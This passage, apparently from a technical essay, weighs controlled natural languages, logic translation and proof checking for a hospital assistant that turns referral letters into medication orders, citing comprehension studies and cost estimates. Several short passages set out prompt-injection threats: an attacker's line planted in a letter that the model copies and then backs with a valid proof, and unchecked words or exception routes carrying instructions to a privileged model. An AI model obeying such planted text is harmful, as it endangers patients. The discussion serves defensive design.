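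Clark and Katz make the check more independent by using a different kind of translator. Their system passes the original sentence to a large, hand-built grammar of English that lists the sentence's possible readings. A program converts each supported reading into logic, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the results. The system certifies the formula if it finds a match, rejects it if it has searched all the readings and found none, and otherwise abstains.

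This caught all of the almost 50,000 errors planted in two benchmarks, including added and missing negations. It also wrongly certified a few of the models' translations. Some of these took "Some nurse is not trained" to mean that no nurse is trained, a reading that the grammar allows but few speakers would choose. Attempto gives each sentence only one reading, so the system couldn't have made that choice there.

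Requiring certificates reduces how many questions a program can answer. When Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer only if every premise and the question had a certificate, all its answers were correct, but on the benchmark with the lowest coverage of the three it answered just 25.5 per cent of the questions. When the program instead used the first translation that ran, it answered 76.5 per cent correctly, but 15 per cent of its answers were wrong. The sentences were simple, and each benchmark needed its own conversion settings, so coverage would probably be lower for hospital prose.

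### Asking the author about differences

Disagreement between translations can show where the original text is unclear. The AWS service returns two conflicting translations with a situation in which they give different results, so someone can choose between them without reading logic.

Acar and Goldweber make this systematic by ordering the candidate formulas from strict to lenient. Suppose a ward rule says only "Do not give potassium chloride if potassium is high", and a model proposes cut-offs of 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0. The 5.0 cut-off is the strictest because it blocks everything the other two block. They look for the most lenient candidate that is still strict enough to enforce, and the strictest one that other people can safely rely on. If those are 5.0 and 6.0, the unclear cases are the levels above 5.0 and up to 6.0. The hospital can then ask the rule's author whether a patient at 5.4 may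 have potassium chloride.

A solver orders the candidates, but a language model compares them with the English. If the model wrongly accepts a candidate, the guarantee fails. The method was safe in all 20 cases that experts reviewed, but 20 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten. In a larger set of 152 requirements, it made at least 3 unsafe choices.

Asking the author about every difference between competing translations works for a rulebook, because the author is usually nearby. A hospital that receives a referral letter has to phone the referring doctor, so it can't ask that often. It could call only when the translations lead to different medical orders.

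### Checking a model's reasoning step by step

A solver can also check a model's argument for its answer. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and tests whether it follows from what came before. In the paper's example, one step is that a child born in 2005 is "at most 18 years old in 2023". That doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so a model supplies the missing premise that age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. With this premise, the solver accepts the step, but "at most 15" would still not follow.

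They tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law.

| Test | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check was a strong sign of a correct final answer for the logic puzzles, which state everything needed to solve them. For the biomedical questions, passing added less than three points to accuracy, and three-quarters of the arguments failed. Accuracy here counts only correct final answers, so an argument could pass with a mistranslated step and still count as a success.

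The invented premises are another weakness. Feng and colleagues note that the system might add "the sky is purple" to complete an argument. They therefore have a model judge each premise, and for the biomedical questions it rated 87.3 per cent of the premises attributed to the source text as supported by that text. On the ward, an argument that an order is safe might depend on the unstated premise that Ann's reading is from today. Stating this premise is useful because a program can look up the date.

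### Proofs that a program can follow

A model could avoid the translation step by writing its argument in a formal language from the start. A proof in such a language lists its premises and gives a reason for every later line. Here is one in plain words:

1. If the level is high, the software blocks the order. (Premise)
2. If the software blocks the order, it alerts a pharmacist. (Premise)
3. The level is high. (Premise)
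4. The software blocks the order. (From 1 and 3)
5. It alerts a pharmacist. (From 2 and 4)

A checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the lines it cites. If line 4 read "It alerts a pharmacist (from 1 and 3)", the checker would reject it, even though the statement is true. Checking a finished proof always ends, but a solver that has to find a proof may run forever if the rules are in a language as expressive as Attempto.

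*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* presents ProofGrid, a benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou that tests whether models can write and check such proofs. Most of its 15 tasks use NDL, a proof language small enough to describe in a short prompt. The symbols have no real-world meaning, so a model can't rely on remembered facts. In some tasks the model must write a whole proof, and in others it must find an error or fill in missing steps.

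Arkoudas and Batzoglou regard controlled languages as formal languages, so they had little reason to prefer controlled English to NDL. On that view, a model writing controlled English would have to be just as precise, and the rules would take longer to explain. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where only a program reads the proofs, but a pharmacist who has to read one might prefer the English.

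The 24 models' scores varied widely. On a basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49 and GPT-4.1 scored 35. On another, o3 scored 22 per cent and o4-mini scored 6. No model solved the hardest tasks. The checker tolerates small notation errors and reports the first serious error. These reports showed that leading models often had a sound plan for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out.

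Models, even the strongest ones, also often wrote steps that they labeled invalid when given the same inference on its own. A developer could look for invalid steps by sending each step back to the model separately, but a proof checker catches them more reliably and uses almost no computation.

All the scores quoted here are for models from 2025 or earlier. They are a poor guide to current models, which are much stronger at mathematics, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou expected models to solve the middle group of tasks soon. To find out whether the inconsistency has gone, someone would have to compare a new model's proofs with its judgements of the individual steps, because higher scores alone wouldn't be enough evidence.

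### Valid arguments, true premises and the model's actual process

A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the record may show 4.2 for Ann when her real level is 5.6. The solver would correctly prove that the order complies with the rule, but the infusion could kill her. The solver can't check her real level, but it can list the premises the conclusion depends on, so that staff know to repeat the blood test.

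A valid proof also need not show how the model reached its answer. The model might copy an order from a line that an attacker planted in the letter, then write a valid proof that the order complies with every rule. Or it might reason well in free prose, as models often do best, and write the proof afterwards. The checker would correctly accept both proofs, because each establishes that the order complies.

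For a single order, the hospital can therefore ignore where the proof came from. But it can't use the proof to predict what the assistant will do with the next letter. If the model copies whatever is in each letter, its orders will be right only when the letters are, and even a hundred valid proofs wouldn't show that it was copying.

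## Do people check controlled text more accurately or faster?

A solver can show that an order complies with every rule, but somebody still has to compare the order with the referral letter. A controlled natural language ought to make that comparison easier, because its sentences are short and regular and have few possible meanings. People understand Attempto much better than formal notations, and in some studies Simplified English reduced mistakes on difficult documents, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether either language helps people catch a language model's mistakes.

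"Checking" an order can mean three different tasks.

- Understanding it: a nurse reads "Give heparin at 20 mL per hour for 10 hours" and can say that the patient will receive 200 mL in total.
- Finding an error in it: a pharmacist who hasn't seen the letter notices that 200 mL per hour for 24 hours exceeds the hospital's cap.
- Matching it to a source: a pharmacist reads the letter beside the order and notices that the doctor asked for 20 mL per hour, not 200.

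Matching matters most for the hospital's assistant, because the tenfold overdose passes the automatic checks. Nearly all the experiments measure understanding.

### Judging statements about diagrams

Researchers can test whether people understand a statement by asking them to choose the right paraphrase. An experiment on Rabbit, another controlled language, gave participants four paraphrases in ordinary English. Kuhn (2009), in *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages*, objects that ordinary English is itself ambiguous, so a participant may misread the paraphrase as well as the statement. Participants can also choose a paraphrase by matching similar words, without understanding either sentence.

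Kuhn, who helped to develop Attempto, replaced the paraphrases with diagrams. Each diagram shows a small world, with icons for people and objects and arrows for relations such as who sees whom. Participants decide whether a statement is true of that world. A diagram can't express a general claim, so anyone judging "Every man loves a woman" has to find each man and follow his arrows. The diagram is also complete, so if Mary has no "sees" arrow to Tom, she doesn't see him.

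In the first experiment, 15 people judged 40 Attempto statements, with five minutes for each set of ten and almost no explanation of the language. They reached a decision 93 per cent of the time, in 21 seconds on average. Of their decisions, 85 per cent were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

That experiment did not compare Attempto with another language. According to *A Brief State of the Art for Ontology Authoring* (2014), Kuhn later compared it with a simplified version of Manchester OWL, a notation for categories and relations in which "Every nurse checks a pump" is roughly `Nurse SubClassOf checks some Pump`. The 64 participants had no higher education in computer science or logic. *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language* (2013) reports that they judged more than 90 per cent of the Attempto statements correctly under a strict time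 limit. They also understood Attempto better than the OWL notation, needed less time to learn it and preferred it.

The 2013 paper adds an experiment with 20 graduates and advanced students of software engineering. Each of them used Attempto and two notations that programmers already use for querying code, SOUL and Prolog. Here is one statement in Attempto and in Prolog:

```
Every component that uses a legacy-component is a core-component.

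is_core_component(x) :- is_component(x), is_legacy_component(y), uses(x,y).
```

For each language, participants had up to ten minutes to study a short explanation with examples, then up to six minutes to judge ten statements about a new diagram. A "don't know" or a missing answer counted as half right.

| Language | Average score out of 10 | Average time, learning and test | Would choose it for documentation |
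|---|---|---|---|
| Attempto | 9.0 | About 9 minutes | 65% |
| Prolog | 7.1 | About 12 minutes | 15% |
| SOUL | 6.1 | About 12 minutes | 20% |

Familiarity can't explain Attempto's lead, since 55 per cent of the participants had used Prolog or something like it and only 30 per cent had used anything like Attempto.

Neither comparison included ordinary English, so the results don't show whether Attempto is easier to understand than a well-written English sentence. They are still a good reason to use Attempto instead of logic when a pharmacist has to approve a rule that a program will enforce. Judging a statement against a diagram is also much easier than the hospital's matching task, because a referral letter, unlike a diagram, is often incomplete and ambiguous.

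### Aircraft maintenance instructions

Researchers have compared Simplified English, now called Simplified Technical English, with ordinary English. Chervak, Drury and Ouellette ran the first of these tests on working mechanics and reported it in the *Phase VI Progress Report* (1996) of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. They gave 175 licensed technicians from eight airline sites one job card each. The test used two easy cards and two difficult ones, each in an ordinary and a simplified version. The difficult cards had longer sentences, and 25 to 31 per cent of their verbs or sentences were passive, compared with 3 to 13 per cent on the easy cards.

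The technicians kept the card while they answered about 20 questions. Many questions came in pairs, the first about a fact and the second about where it appeared on the card. Where the two versions used different words for the same object, the question used a third word, so that neither group could simply match terms. The test therefore measured how well the technicians understood the card and located information on it, but not whether they could find errors in it.

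| Group | Errors, ordinary English | Errors, Simplified English |
|---|---|---|
| All technicians (175) | 18% | 14% |
| Easy cards | 17% | 19% |
| Difficult cards | 18% | 11% |
| Native speakers (157) | 17% | 15% |
| Non-native speakers (18) | 31% | 13% |

The benefit came from the difficult cards, and the small rise on the easy ones was not statistically significant. *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), the conference paper on the same study, reports a significant improvement overall. But in the main test of the full analysis, which took account of the card and the technician's age, the overall effect of Simplified English was not quite significant (p = 0.073), though its effect differed significantly between cards.

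A second test, which separated native from non-native speakers, found a highly significant overall effect, with accuracy rising from 76 to 86 per cent. Those two figures match an unweighted average of the two groups' scores, which gives the 18 non-native speakers as much weight as the 157 native speakers. The large effect for non-native speakers is based on comparing nine people with nine others.

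Shubert and colleagues had run a similar test on 127 engineering students, using two maintenance procedures. According to the FAA report, the simplified version helped students understand the text and find information in it, but only for the more complex procedure.

Kuhn's survey of controlled languages cites these two studies as evidence that Simplified English works. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviews them alongside three others from the 1990s that found no significant advantage. Two of those three, by Eckert and by Stewart, tested only non-native speakers, the group that seemed to benefit most in the FAA study. None of the five experiments found that Simplified English saved time.

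Later work with non-native speakers was also discouraging. Drury and Ma (2005), in *Language error in aviation maintenance*, tested several aids, including Simplified English, on 254 maintenance staff in Chinese-speaking countries. Only a Chinese translation made a significant difference. With it, staff worked about 10 per cent faster and about as accurately. A nurse who struggles with English might therefore benefit more from a translated order than from a controlled one.

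Chervak and Drury tested performance rather than comprehension by having people maintain a small engine using original, simplified or hybrid instructions. People made fewer errors with the Simplified English instructions but more with the hybrid ones. However, Jahchan and colleagues list Chervak's 1996 thesis on maintenance performance, which may describe the same experiment, among the studies with no significant result. If other studies confirm the hybrid result, a hospital that mixes controlled sentences with ordinary ones may see more errors.

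A controlled text can also be too short. Jahchan and colleagues describe a 1976 NASA experiment in which pilots responded about a second sooner to the spoken warning "The fuel pressure is low" than to "Fuel low", even though the sentence takes longer to say. The result may not hold for written text, but it is a reason to test the hospital's full sentence against a bare line such as "heparin 20 10".

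Comprehension tests of this kind use questions that can be answered from the document, so they don't measure what the writer lost in simplifying it. Jahchan and colleagues criticise a Plain English example that turns "high-quality learning environments" into "good schools". A reader could understand the new sentence fully without learning that the original also covered universities or teaching at home. Similarly, a nurse could score full marks on a test of an order that left out the letter's instruction to stop if the patient bleeds.

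Sound experiments on how people read requirements written in templates are hard to find. Darif and colleagues found that most approaches had either no validation or only worked examples. The human studies they describe address other questions, such as whether templates help analysts write more complete requirements. One comparison of five templates scored requirements against 39 quality rules, which measures the text rather than how readers understand it.

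### Reviewing what a model wrote

Recent studies of people reviewing model outputs are closer to the hospital's problem, but none tests a controlled natural language or compares free text with structured text.

In *TEN* (2025), 21 spreadsheet users checked and corrected tables that two versions of a system had extracted from financial text. Both versions produced tables, so the study doesn't compare tables with another format. If a participant overlooked an important error, such as a missing row, the researcher running the session gave a hint. That was reasonable for comparing how much work each version left to do, but it means the study can't show how often people miss errors.

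*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes an audit of a system that fills in forms during healthcare calls. Experts rechecked every field in a random 2.5 per cent of calls, a matching task with the call as the source. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117 and 0.17 per cent of the fields, or about one in 850 and one in 600. The audit measured only the system's accuracy and treated the experts as always right, so any mistake they missed counted as a correct field. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when they see hundreds of correct fields for every wrong one, but the audit didn't measure this.

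Whether people check controlled text more accurately or faster is still an open question, even for database queries, which people have checked for decades. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compares ways for people who know SQL to query a database and concludes that its data can't show whether users catch a query that is "quietly wrong". It proposes planting errors in valid queries and counting how many users notice, and also testing people who can't read SQL to see whether their confidence exceeds the accuracy of the results.

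On this evidence, the hospital has some reason to expect that staff will understand a controlled order or rule, especially a complicated one. It has much less reason to expect that they will notice a wrong number, and none to expect that they will work faster than with ordinary English. Even if staff read the order more quickly, they probably spend most of their matching time on the letter, which remains free prose.

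### Reading a defined sentence in its everyday sense

Because Attempto looks like English, readers may assume that it means what English usually means, whereas a formal notation looks unfamiliar, so they know they have to learn it.

In Kuhn's first experiment, most participants misjudged 5 of the 40 statements. One was a true statement with "or" that many people marked false. Kuhn thinks they probably rejected it because "and" would have described the diagram more precisely. He thinks it less likely that they took "or" to mean "one or the other but not both", because the same people handled another "or" correctly. Another was an if–then statement that logic counts as true because its condition was false. Two more contained "nothing but presents", which people took to imply at least one present.

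Misreading "nothing but" could harm a hospital patient. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to have saline and no other infusion, and the assistant proposes this order in Attempto: "Ann receives nothing but saline-infusions." A pharmacist would probably take it to mean that Ann will get saline. By the defined meaning, the hospital also complies if Ann gets no infusion at all, so a program that checks the order would report no problem even if she became dehydrated as a result.

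Kuhn expects people to make the same mistakes in other languages, and reports that the "nothing but" error also occurs with OWL. His later comparisons support this, since people did worse with the formal notations overall. But a mistake matters more when nobody suspects it. When four of the problem statements are excluded, 92 per cent of decisions are right, so a designer could remove much of the risk by banning a few expressions. The hospital could require "Ann receives at least 1 saline-infusion" as a separate sentence.

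The narrow order language avoids logical words, but its defined terms can still differ from their customary meanings. Suppose the hospital defines "heparin" as its standard bag of 50 units per mL. A nurse who has just arrived from a hospital with bags of 100 units per mL may take "heparin at 20 mL per hour" to mean 2,000 units an hour instead of 1,000. No word in the order is difficult, so nothing prompts the nurse to look up the definition.

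### Tidy form and misplaced trust

The other worry is that people trust a false statement more when it looks orderly. Suppose a faxed letter has a smudge after "20", and the assistant reads it as 200. In free prose, the assistant might write, "The letter seems to ask for 200 mL per hour, although the last digit is unclear." In the order language, it writes "Give heparin at 200 mL per hour for 10 hours", which looks as certain as a correct order, so the pharmacist can't tell that the digit was unclear. If the screen also shows a green tick because the order parses, the pharmacist may think the tick means that the dose is right.

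Free prose could mislead people too. A model can write a fluent, confident explanation for a wrong dose, while a bare order at least has no explanation that could persuade the reader. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

The only relevant measurement in these studies is indirect. The FAA's technicians rated their job cards on fifteen scales, including ease of understanding and simplicity of the English. No scale showed a significant overall difference between the ordinary and simplified versions, even though the simplified ones reduced errors on the difficult cards, so the controlled wording evidently didn't impress the technicians much. But the ratings are weak evidence about false content, because the researchers didn't ask about trust and the cards contained no deliberate errors.

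The hospital can restore some of the lost clues without giving up closed fields. The model could enter "unknown" for a number it can't read, and the screen could show the passage in the letter that each number came from. The pharmacist would then compare "200" with the smudged original. Each tick should be labelled with what the program checked, such as "within the hospital's limits".

### An experiment that would settle the matter

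The experiment would need to measure matching directly, with people who do this work. Pharmacists and nurses, including some who speak English as a second language, would review proposed orders beside the referral letters. Each order would appear in one of three forms:

1. ordinary prose, as a model would normally write it
2. a form with labelled fields for drug, rate and duration
3. a sentence in the controlled language.

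The labelled form is essential because, without it, a good result for the controlled sentence could come merely from its brevity or closed fields. All three forms must have the same content, so the researchers should write them from a single record and plant the same errors in each. They shouldn't let a model write each version separately, because format also changes how many errors a model makes, as *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) found with small models.

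Reviewers would use all three forms, in varying order, but see each letter only once. Half the letters would be simple and half complicated. About one order in ten would contain an error, such as an extra zero, a similar drug name or a missing condition. A few orders would accurately copy a dangerous request, to test whether reviewers who focus on matching the order to the letter stop checking whether it is safe.

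The researchers would need about 200 wrong orders per form to distinguish a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 90 per cent. If one order in ten is wrong, forty reviewers who each see 50 orders in every form would provide that many. A few more reviewers would be wise, because judgements by the same person aren't independent. A second group should see far fewer wrong orders, since a good system would get much less than a tenth of its orders wrong.

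The main outcomes would be the share of wrong orders and the share of correct orders that reviewers reject, and the time per order. Reviewers would also state their confidence in each decision. Short separate tests would cover understanding and finding errors without the letter.

Both rejection rates are necessary, because a change of form could affect people's ability to tell right from wrong orders or just their willingness to approve them. A standard measure of that ability is

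d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong orders rejected, F is the share of correct orders rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Here are some invented results:

| Form | Wrong orders rejected | Correct orders rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Controlled sentence | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |

The reviewers in this example distinguish right from wrong orders about equally well in both forms. They miss more errors in the controlled sentences because they approve more of those sentences, whether right or wrong, which is consistent with misplaced trust. A study that counted only missed errors would wrongly conclude that controlled sentences are harder to check.

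To test the objection that reviewers will read words in their everyday sense, the researchers would add rules with expressions such as "nothing but" and "or", and ask reviewers whether given treatments comply. Half the reviewers would first have a ten-minute lesson in the controlled language. If the lesson removed most of the mistakes, the hospital could solve the problem with training; otherwise, it should ban those expressions.

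People would have to check the controlled sentence with a higher d′ or in less time than both other forms, without becoming more confident in wrong decisions. If they did just as well with the labelled form, the hospital could use that form for orders and keep controlled sentences for rules, which don't fit into three fields.

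## What does it cost to adopt a controlled language?

Most of the cost of a controlled natural language is staff time. Specialists have to define the vocabulary, writers have to learn it, and somebody has to deal with whatever it can't express. Industrial companies have done this work since the 1970s. A language model can now do much of the rewriting, but a person still has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. For a hospital, adoption is probably worth the cost only if it prevents rare and very expensive errors, and the hospital has no good way to measure how many it would prevent.

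### Caterpillar's two languages

In the early 1970s Caterpillar, the American maker of earthmoving machines, had more than 20,000 service publications and readers who spoke more than 50 languages. Translating everything would have produced over a million publications. Caterpillar instead created an 800-word controlled language, Caterpillar Fundamental English, and asked its mechanics abroad to learn it. Verbeke, who managed service training, reports in *Caterpillar Fundamental English* (1973) that about 85 writers received a kit with the vocabulary, guidelines and sample rewrites, and that mechanics took a 30-lesson course in reading the words. He called the arrangement a "closed circuit" because it worked only if writers kept to the words that mechanics had learned.

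Caterpillar stopped using the language in 1982. Kamprath, Adolphson and colleagues list several reasons in *Controlled Language for Multilingual Document Production* (1998). New hydraulics and electronics needed more words, many technicians didn't learn the language, and staff turnover of up to 25 per cent meant constant retraining. Perhaps the most important reason was that Caterpillar couldn't enforce the rules without extensive manual editing. Very few of the documents labelled as written in the language followed its rules, especially in the later years, and many mechanics who had taken the course couldn't read them.

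The second language, Caterpillar Technical English, began in 1991. It prepared English text for machine translation, so mechanics no longer had to learn a controlled language. Its developers extracted about 120,000 candidate terms from old manuals, and experts cut the list to about 65,000. Caterpillar's own linguists, pilot authors and trainers spent roughly 30 person-years on the work from 1992 to 1997, or about five full-time posts a year, and two outside organisations did further work. Caterpillar held lunchtime seminars for a year before formal training began. This time it could enforce the rules, because a program parsed every sentence and editors reviewed the finished documents.

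The restrictions did reduce ambiguity. *Controlled Language for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Mitamura, 1999) reports a test on about 750 sentences in which the average number of possible grammatical analyses per sentence fell from 27.0 to 1.04. Part of that reduction came from asking writers which meaning they intended.

Few companies could have justified the expense of Caterpillar's controlled language. Caterpillar wrote over 100,000 new pages a year, with about 150 authors in one building, and planned to translate them into as many as 35 languages. In *Controlled English Advantages for Translated and Original English Documents*, Hayes, Maxwell and Schmandt (1996) say that the initial costs are hard to justify at much lower volumes. Their employer, which helped to build Caterpillar's system, designed a looser language for Diebold, another manufacturer, that allowed unknown words and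 left translation to people. During a pilot, Hayes and his colleagues forecast that this language would cut translation costs by about 25 per cent.

### Why reading is easier than writing

Readers can understand "Do a check of the pump" without training in Simplified Technical English, but a writer has to know that "Check the pump" breaks the rules, because the dictionary allows "check" only as a noun. Controlled languages look so much like ordinary English that writers can break a rule without noticing. ASD recommends that writers have advanced English (level C1 on the European scale), although the language exists partly for readers with only basic English. Vermeulen (2016) says in *How to Implement Simplified Technical English and Write Clearer Documentation* that Simplified Technical English is hard to learn by self-study.

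At Caterpillar, too, two American dealers in a small test preferred manuals in the controlled language, but Hayes and colleagues acknowledge a "significant productivity hit" for the manuals' writers.

Developers have tried three main ways to help writers. A predictive editor, like the ones Kuhn designed grammars for, lists every word that could come next. The writer can't produce an invalid sentence but may have trouble working out how to write the intended one. With menus, the writer chooses the content and a program composes the sentence. This would suit the hospital's order language, which needs only three menus, for the drug, rate and duration. The third approach lets people write freely and then reports errors.

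Writers using larger controlled languages usually get help from error reports, which take training to use. *Tools for STE*, guidance from the group that maintains Simplified Technical English (STEMG), warns that checkers raise false alarms and can't judge whether a text makes sense. It advises companies to train writers in the language itself so that they can recognise incorrect error messages. The software is comparatively cheap. One checker costs £400 per user per year, according to the seller's page, *Term checker for ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English, issue 9*, but each organisation must add its own technical terms.

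Some checkers also prompt writers to resolve ambiguities. Caterpillar's had them choose whether "charge" meant charging a battery or pressurising a gas cylinder. Writers found this annoying when one meaning was plainly irrelevant, so the developers let them state the topic in advance. Sometimes the checker found only one permitted reading, the wrong one, and accepted it without prompting the writer. Mitamura gives the example of "left and right sides", where the checker treated "left" as a noun.

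### What a language model changes

People can write ordinary English and have a language model convert it into a controlled language. The writer no longer has to know every rule, but somebody has to compare the two texts.

In *Expert in the Loop*, Nieminen (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on maintenance texts from Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and on examples that Saab's technical writers had corrected. Experts then compared its answers with the original model's and with a human-written or human-edited version. Many of the tasks involved rewriting text in Simplified Technical English.

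| Version | Ranked best, out of 66 ratings |
|---|---|
| Trained model | 30 |
| Human-written or human-edited | 25 |
| Untrained model | 11 |

The table doesn't show that the model writes better than Saab's staff, because the published manuals had lost their list formatting for the test and experts had produced some of the other human versions by editing the untrained model's output. The comments are more useful, since they describe specific errors. One rewrite was good Simplified Technical English but had lost some of the meaning, and another left out a security step from the start of the source text. A checker would not detect that omission, because every remaining sentence could be correct.

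Translation into logic has the same problem. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a system that used GPT-4o to translate 112 aerospace requirements. All 112 formulas were valid, and 88.4 per cent exactly matched the reference, but 13 did not. Some of those 13 may have been equivalent to the reference, but a reviewer would have to read all 112 to find the wrong ones. On another test, 93.7 per cent of the formulas from Quansah and Bonnah's system were well formed, but only 27.8 per cent had the right meaning.

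A controlled language can make the review easier if the model writes in it and a program then translates it into logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, by the developers of FRET's probability extension, reports that in one project going through FRETISH was significantly more accurate than translating straight into temporal logic. Engineers can also read the FRETISH version.

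Whoever wrote the original should review the rewrite, since they know what it was meant to say. They should start from the original and check that its content appears in the rewrite, because reading only the rewrite won't reveal a missing step. A program can help by listing every number, unit, warning and "not" that appears in only one version.

### What organisations use now

Simplified Technical English is still in use. Zambrini reports in *ASD-STE100 Issue 9* that the current issue took three years of work. The next is due in January 2028. ASD says the renewable energy and medical device industries also use the language.

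*ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 white paper from the standard's maintainers, STEMG, says that technical writers already use language models extensively for drafting and translation. It warns that automated compliance checks vary in accuracy, and recommends that AI assist authors but not replace them. *Tools for STE* says that no checking tool can convert ordinary text into the controlled language. Saab's trial suggests that a tool can produce a draft this way, but that the draft still needs human review.

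Evidence on time saved is limited. The trade magazine tcworld reports a vendor's claim that AI suggestions can cut rewriting and review time by up to 75 per cent, but doesn't explain how this was measured. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025) reports time savings at an IT consultancy where models filled in fixed specification templates from meeting notes, though analysts had to review the output.

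All these organisations use controlled languages or templates for documents that people read. It is hard to find reports from operators who use a controlled natural language for messages between a model and its tools. Developers more often use schemas, which most model providers can enforce, according to Jacob and colleagues. The best cost figures for the hospital therefore come from related systems.

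### Costs in a language model system

| Cost | Nearest measured figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and maintaining the language | About 5 full-time staff a year for six years | Caterpillar's 70,000-term language (Kamprath and colleagues) |
| Running a second model | 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost of an undefended agent | Nikolić and colleagues' web agents |
| Added delay | Output slower by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 | JSON constraints on two models with 8 billion parameters |
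| Added tokens | 5 to 20 per answer | Reasoning in prose, then adding a structured answer |
| Messages that don't fit | 12% of statements | Rimay, the language for financial software |

The first figure is far too high for a language with 40 drug names. But someone has to maintain even a small language. Kamprath and colleagues had to recheck their usage examples after every improvement to the grammar. When the hospital adds a drug, someone has to set its limits, update the prompt and the grammar, and rerun the test letters. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* adds that developers often have to connect several incompatible tools, because the field lacks common standards.

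A second model needn't double the running cost, because the privileged model reads a short order instead of the whole letter. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines a translator's cost as the run time and energy it uses per instruction. This definition makes sense for a robot that must work offline. In a hospital, a few minutes of a pharmacist's time would cost far more than the translator's run time or energy.

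A restricted system may also perform worse. The bug-fixing agent with closed fields repaired about a third fewer bugs, and some models reason less accurately in a fixed format. These losses should be small for a letter that states a drug and two numbers.

### Messages the language can't express

Some letters won't fit the controlled language. One might request a drug that isn't on the list, and another might read "20 mL per hour for 10 hours, but stop if she bleeds". The second is more dangerous because its drug, rate and duration all fit, so the model can write a valid order that omits the condition without any warning. The hospital therefore needs "unknown" values for the drug, rate and duration, and a closed field for whether the letter contains anything else that affects the order.

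If the model sets that field to yes or leaves a value unknown, the system should stop the order and put the original letter in a pharmacist's queue. It shouldn't pick the nearest order the grammar allows, or pass the troublesome sentence to the privileged model as free text. The pharmacist can enter the order through the menus or prescribe outside the system. The software should record the reason from a fixed list, so staff can see which gaps are common.

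Exceptions to a controlled language can easily become routine. When a new product needed a word that Caterpillar's dictionary lacked, writers could publish a section without approval. Kamprath and colleagues report that this tempted writers to skip the check for the whole section. Caterpillar solved the problem by "shielding" the missing term. The software automatically submitted a request for the new word, ignored the word for the time being and checked everything else.

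The hospital could do something similar by replacing an unlisted drug's name with a placeholder such as `drug_1` and still checking the rate and duration. It needs the placeholder because an unchecked word, though harmless in a maintenance manual, could carry an injected instruction to the privileged model. Only the pharmacist should see the original name, and the system should hold the order until the pharmacist has dealt with it.

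Attackers can also choose the exception route by writing a letter that doesn't fit the closed fields. If that route leads to a model that reads free text and can place orders, the fields protect only against attackers who don't think to use it.

Mitamura warns that authors sometimes request redundant terms, and that the vocabulary soon becomes unmanageable unless someone screens the requests carefully. In the hospital's language, each new drug adds 4,800 possible orders (200 rates times 24 durations), so a pharmacist should approve the drug before it is added.

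### A break-even rule

A controlled language is worth adopting if, over a year,

review time saved + expected loss avoided > fixed cost of the language + cost of handling exceptions

The expected loss avoided is the number of serious errors prevented per year multiplied by the cost of each. The hospital must subtract any errors that the language causes, such as dropped conditions.

Here are some assumptions for the hospital. None of them is a measurement.

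- It receives 20,000 letters a year, and 10 per cent don't fit the language.
- Staff save 1 minute on each letter that fits and spend 10 extra minutes on each that doesn't. Their time costs £1 a minute.
- The language costs £60,000 a year in fixed costs, including the second model and part of the time of a pharmacist and an engineer.
- It prevents one serious dosing error every five years, and each error would cost £500,000.

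The hospital then saves £18,000 in review time and avoids an expected loss of £100,000 a year. It spends £60,000 on the language and £20,000 on exceptions, so its net gain is £38,000. The next table shows the net gain when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Less favourable | Yearly result | More favourable | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per letter that fits | 0 | +£20,000 | 2 | +£56,000 |
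| Letters that don't fit | 20% | +£16,000 | 5% | +£49,000 |
| Fixed cost | £90,000 | +£8,000 | £40,000 | +£58,000 |
| Serious errors prevented | None | −£62,000 | One every two years | +£188,000 |

The result depends mainly on how many serious errors the language prevents. With the other assumptions unchanged, the hospital breaks even if the language prevents one such error every eight years, or one in about 160,000 letters. A trial lasting a few months would reveal almost nothing about this number, though it would measure the other three quantities well, so the hospital would have to estimate it from past incidents and tests with planted errors. The time saved is also doubtful, since no experiment shows that people check controlled text faster, but the hospital would still gain if it saved no time.

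By the same rule, and under the original assumptions, the language is no longer worthwhile when more than about 27 per cent of letters don't fit it. The hospital should therefore track that share every month.

The cost per letter also depends on the number of letters. A fixed cost of £60,000 comes to £3 a letter for 20,000 letters and £30 a letter for 2,000. A small hospital might therefore do better with a form that has the same three menus and no language model.

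### Which tasks suit restriction

A controlled language is worth adopting when messages are frequent and similar, and when a wrong one does serious harm, but not when most of a message's value comes from content the language's designer couldn't have listed in advance.

| Task | What fits closed fields | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Medical orders | Drug, rate, duration | The patient's history and the doctor's reasons |
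| Permissions | Folders, tools, spending limits | "Nothing sensitive" |
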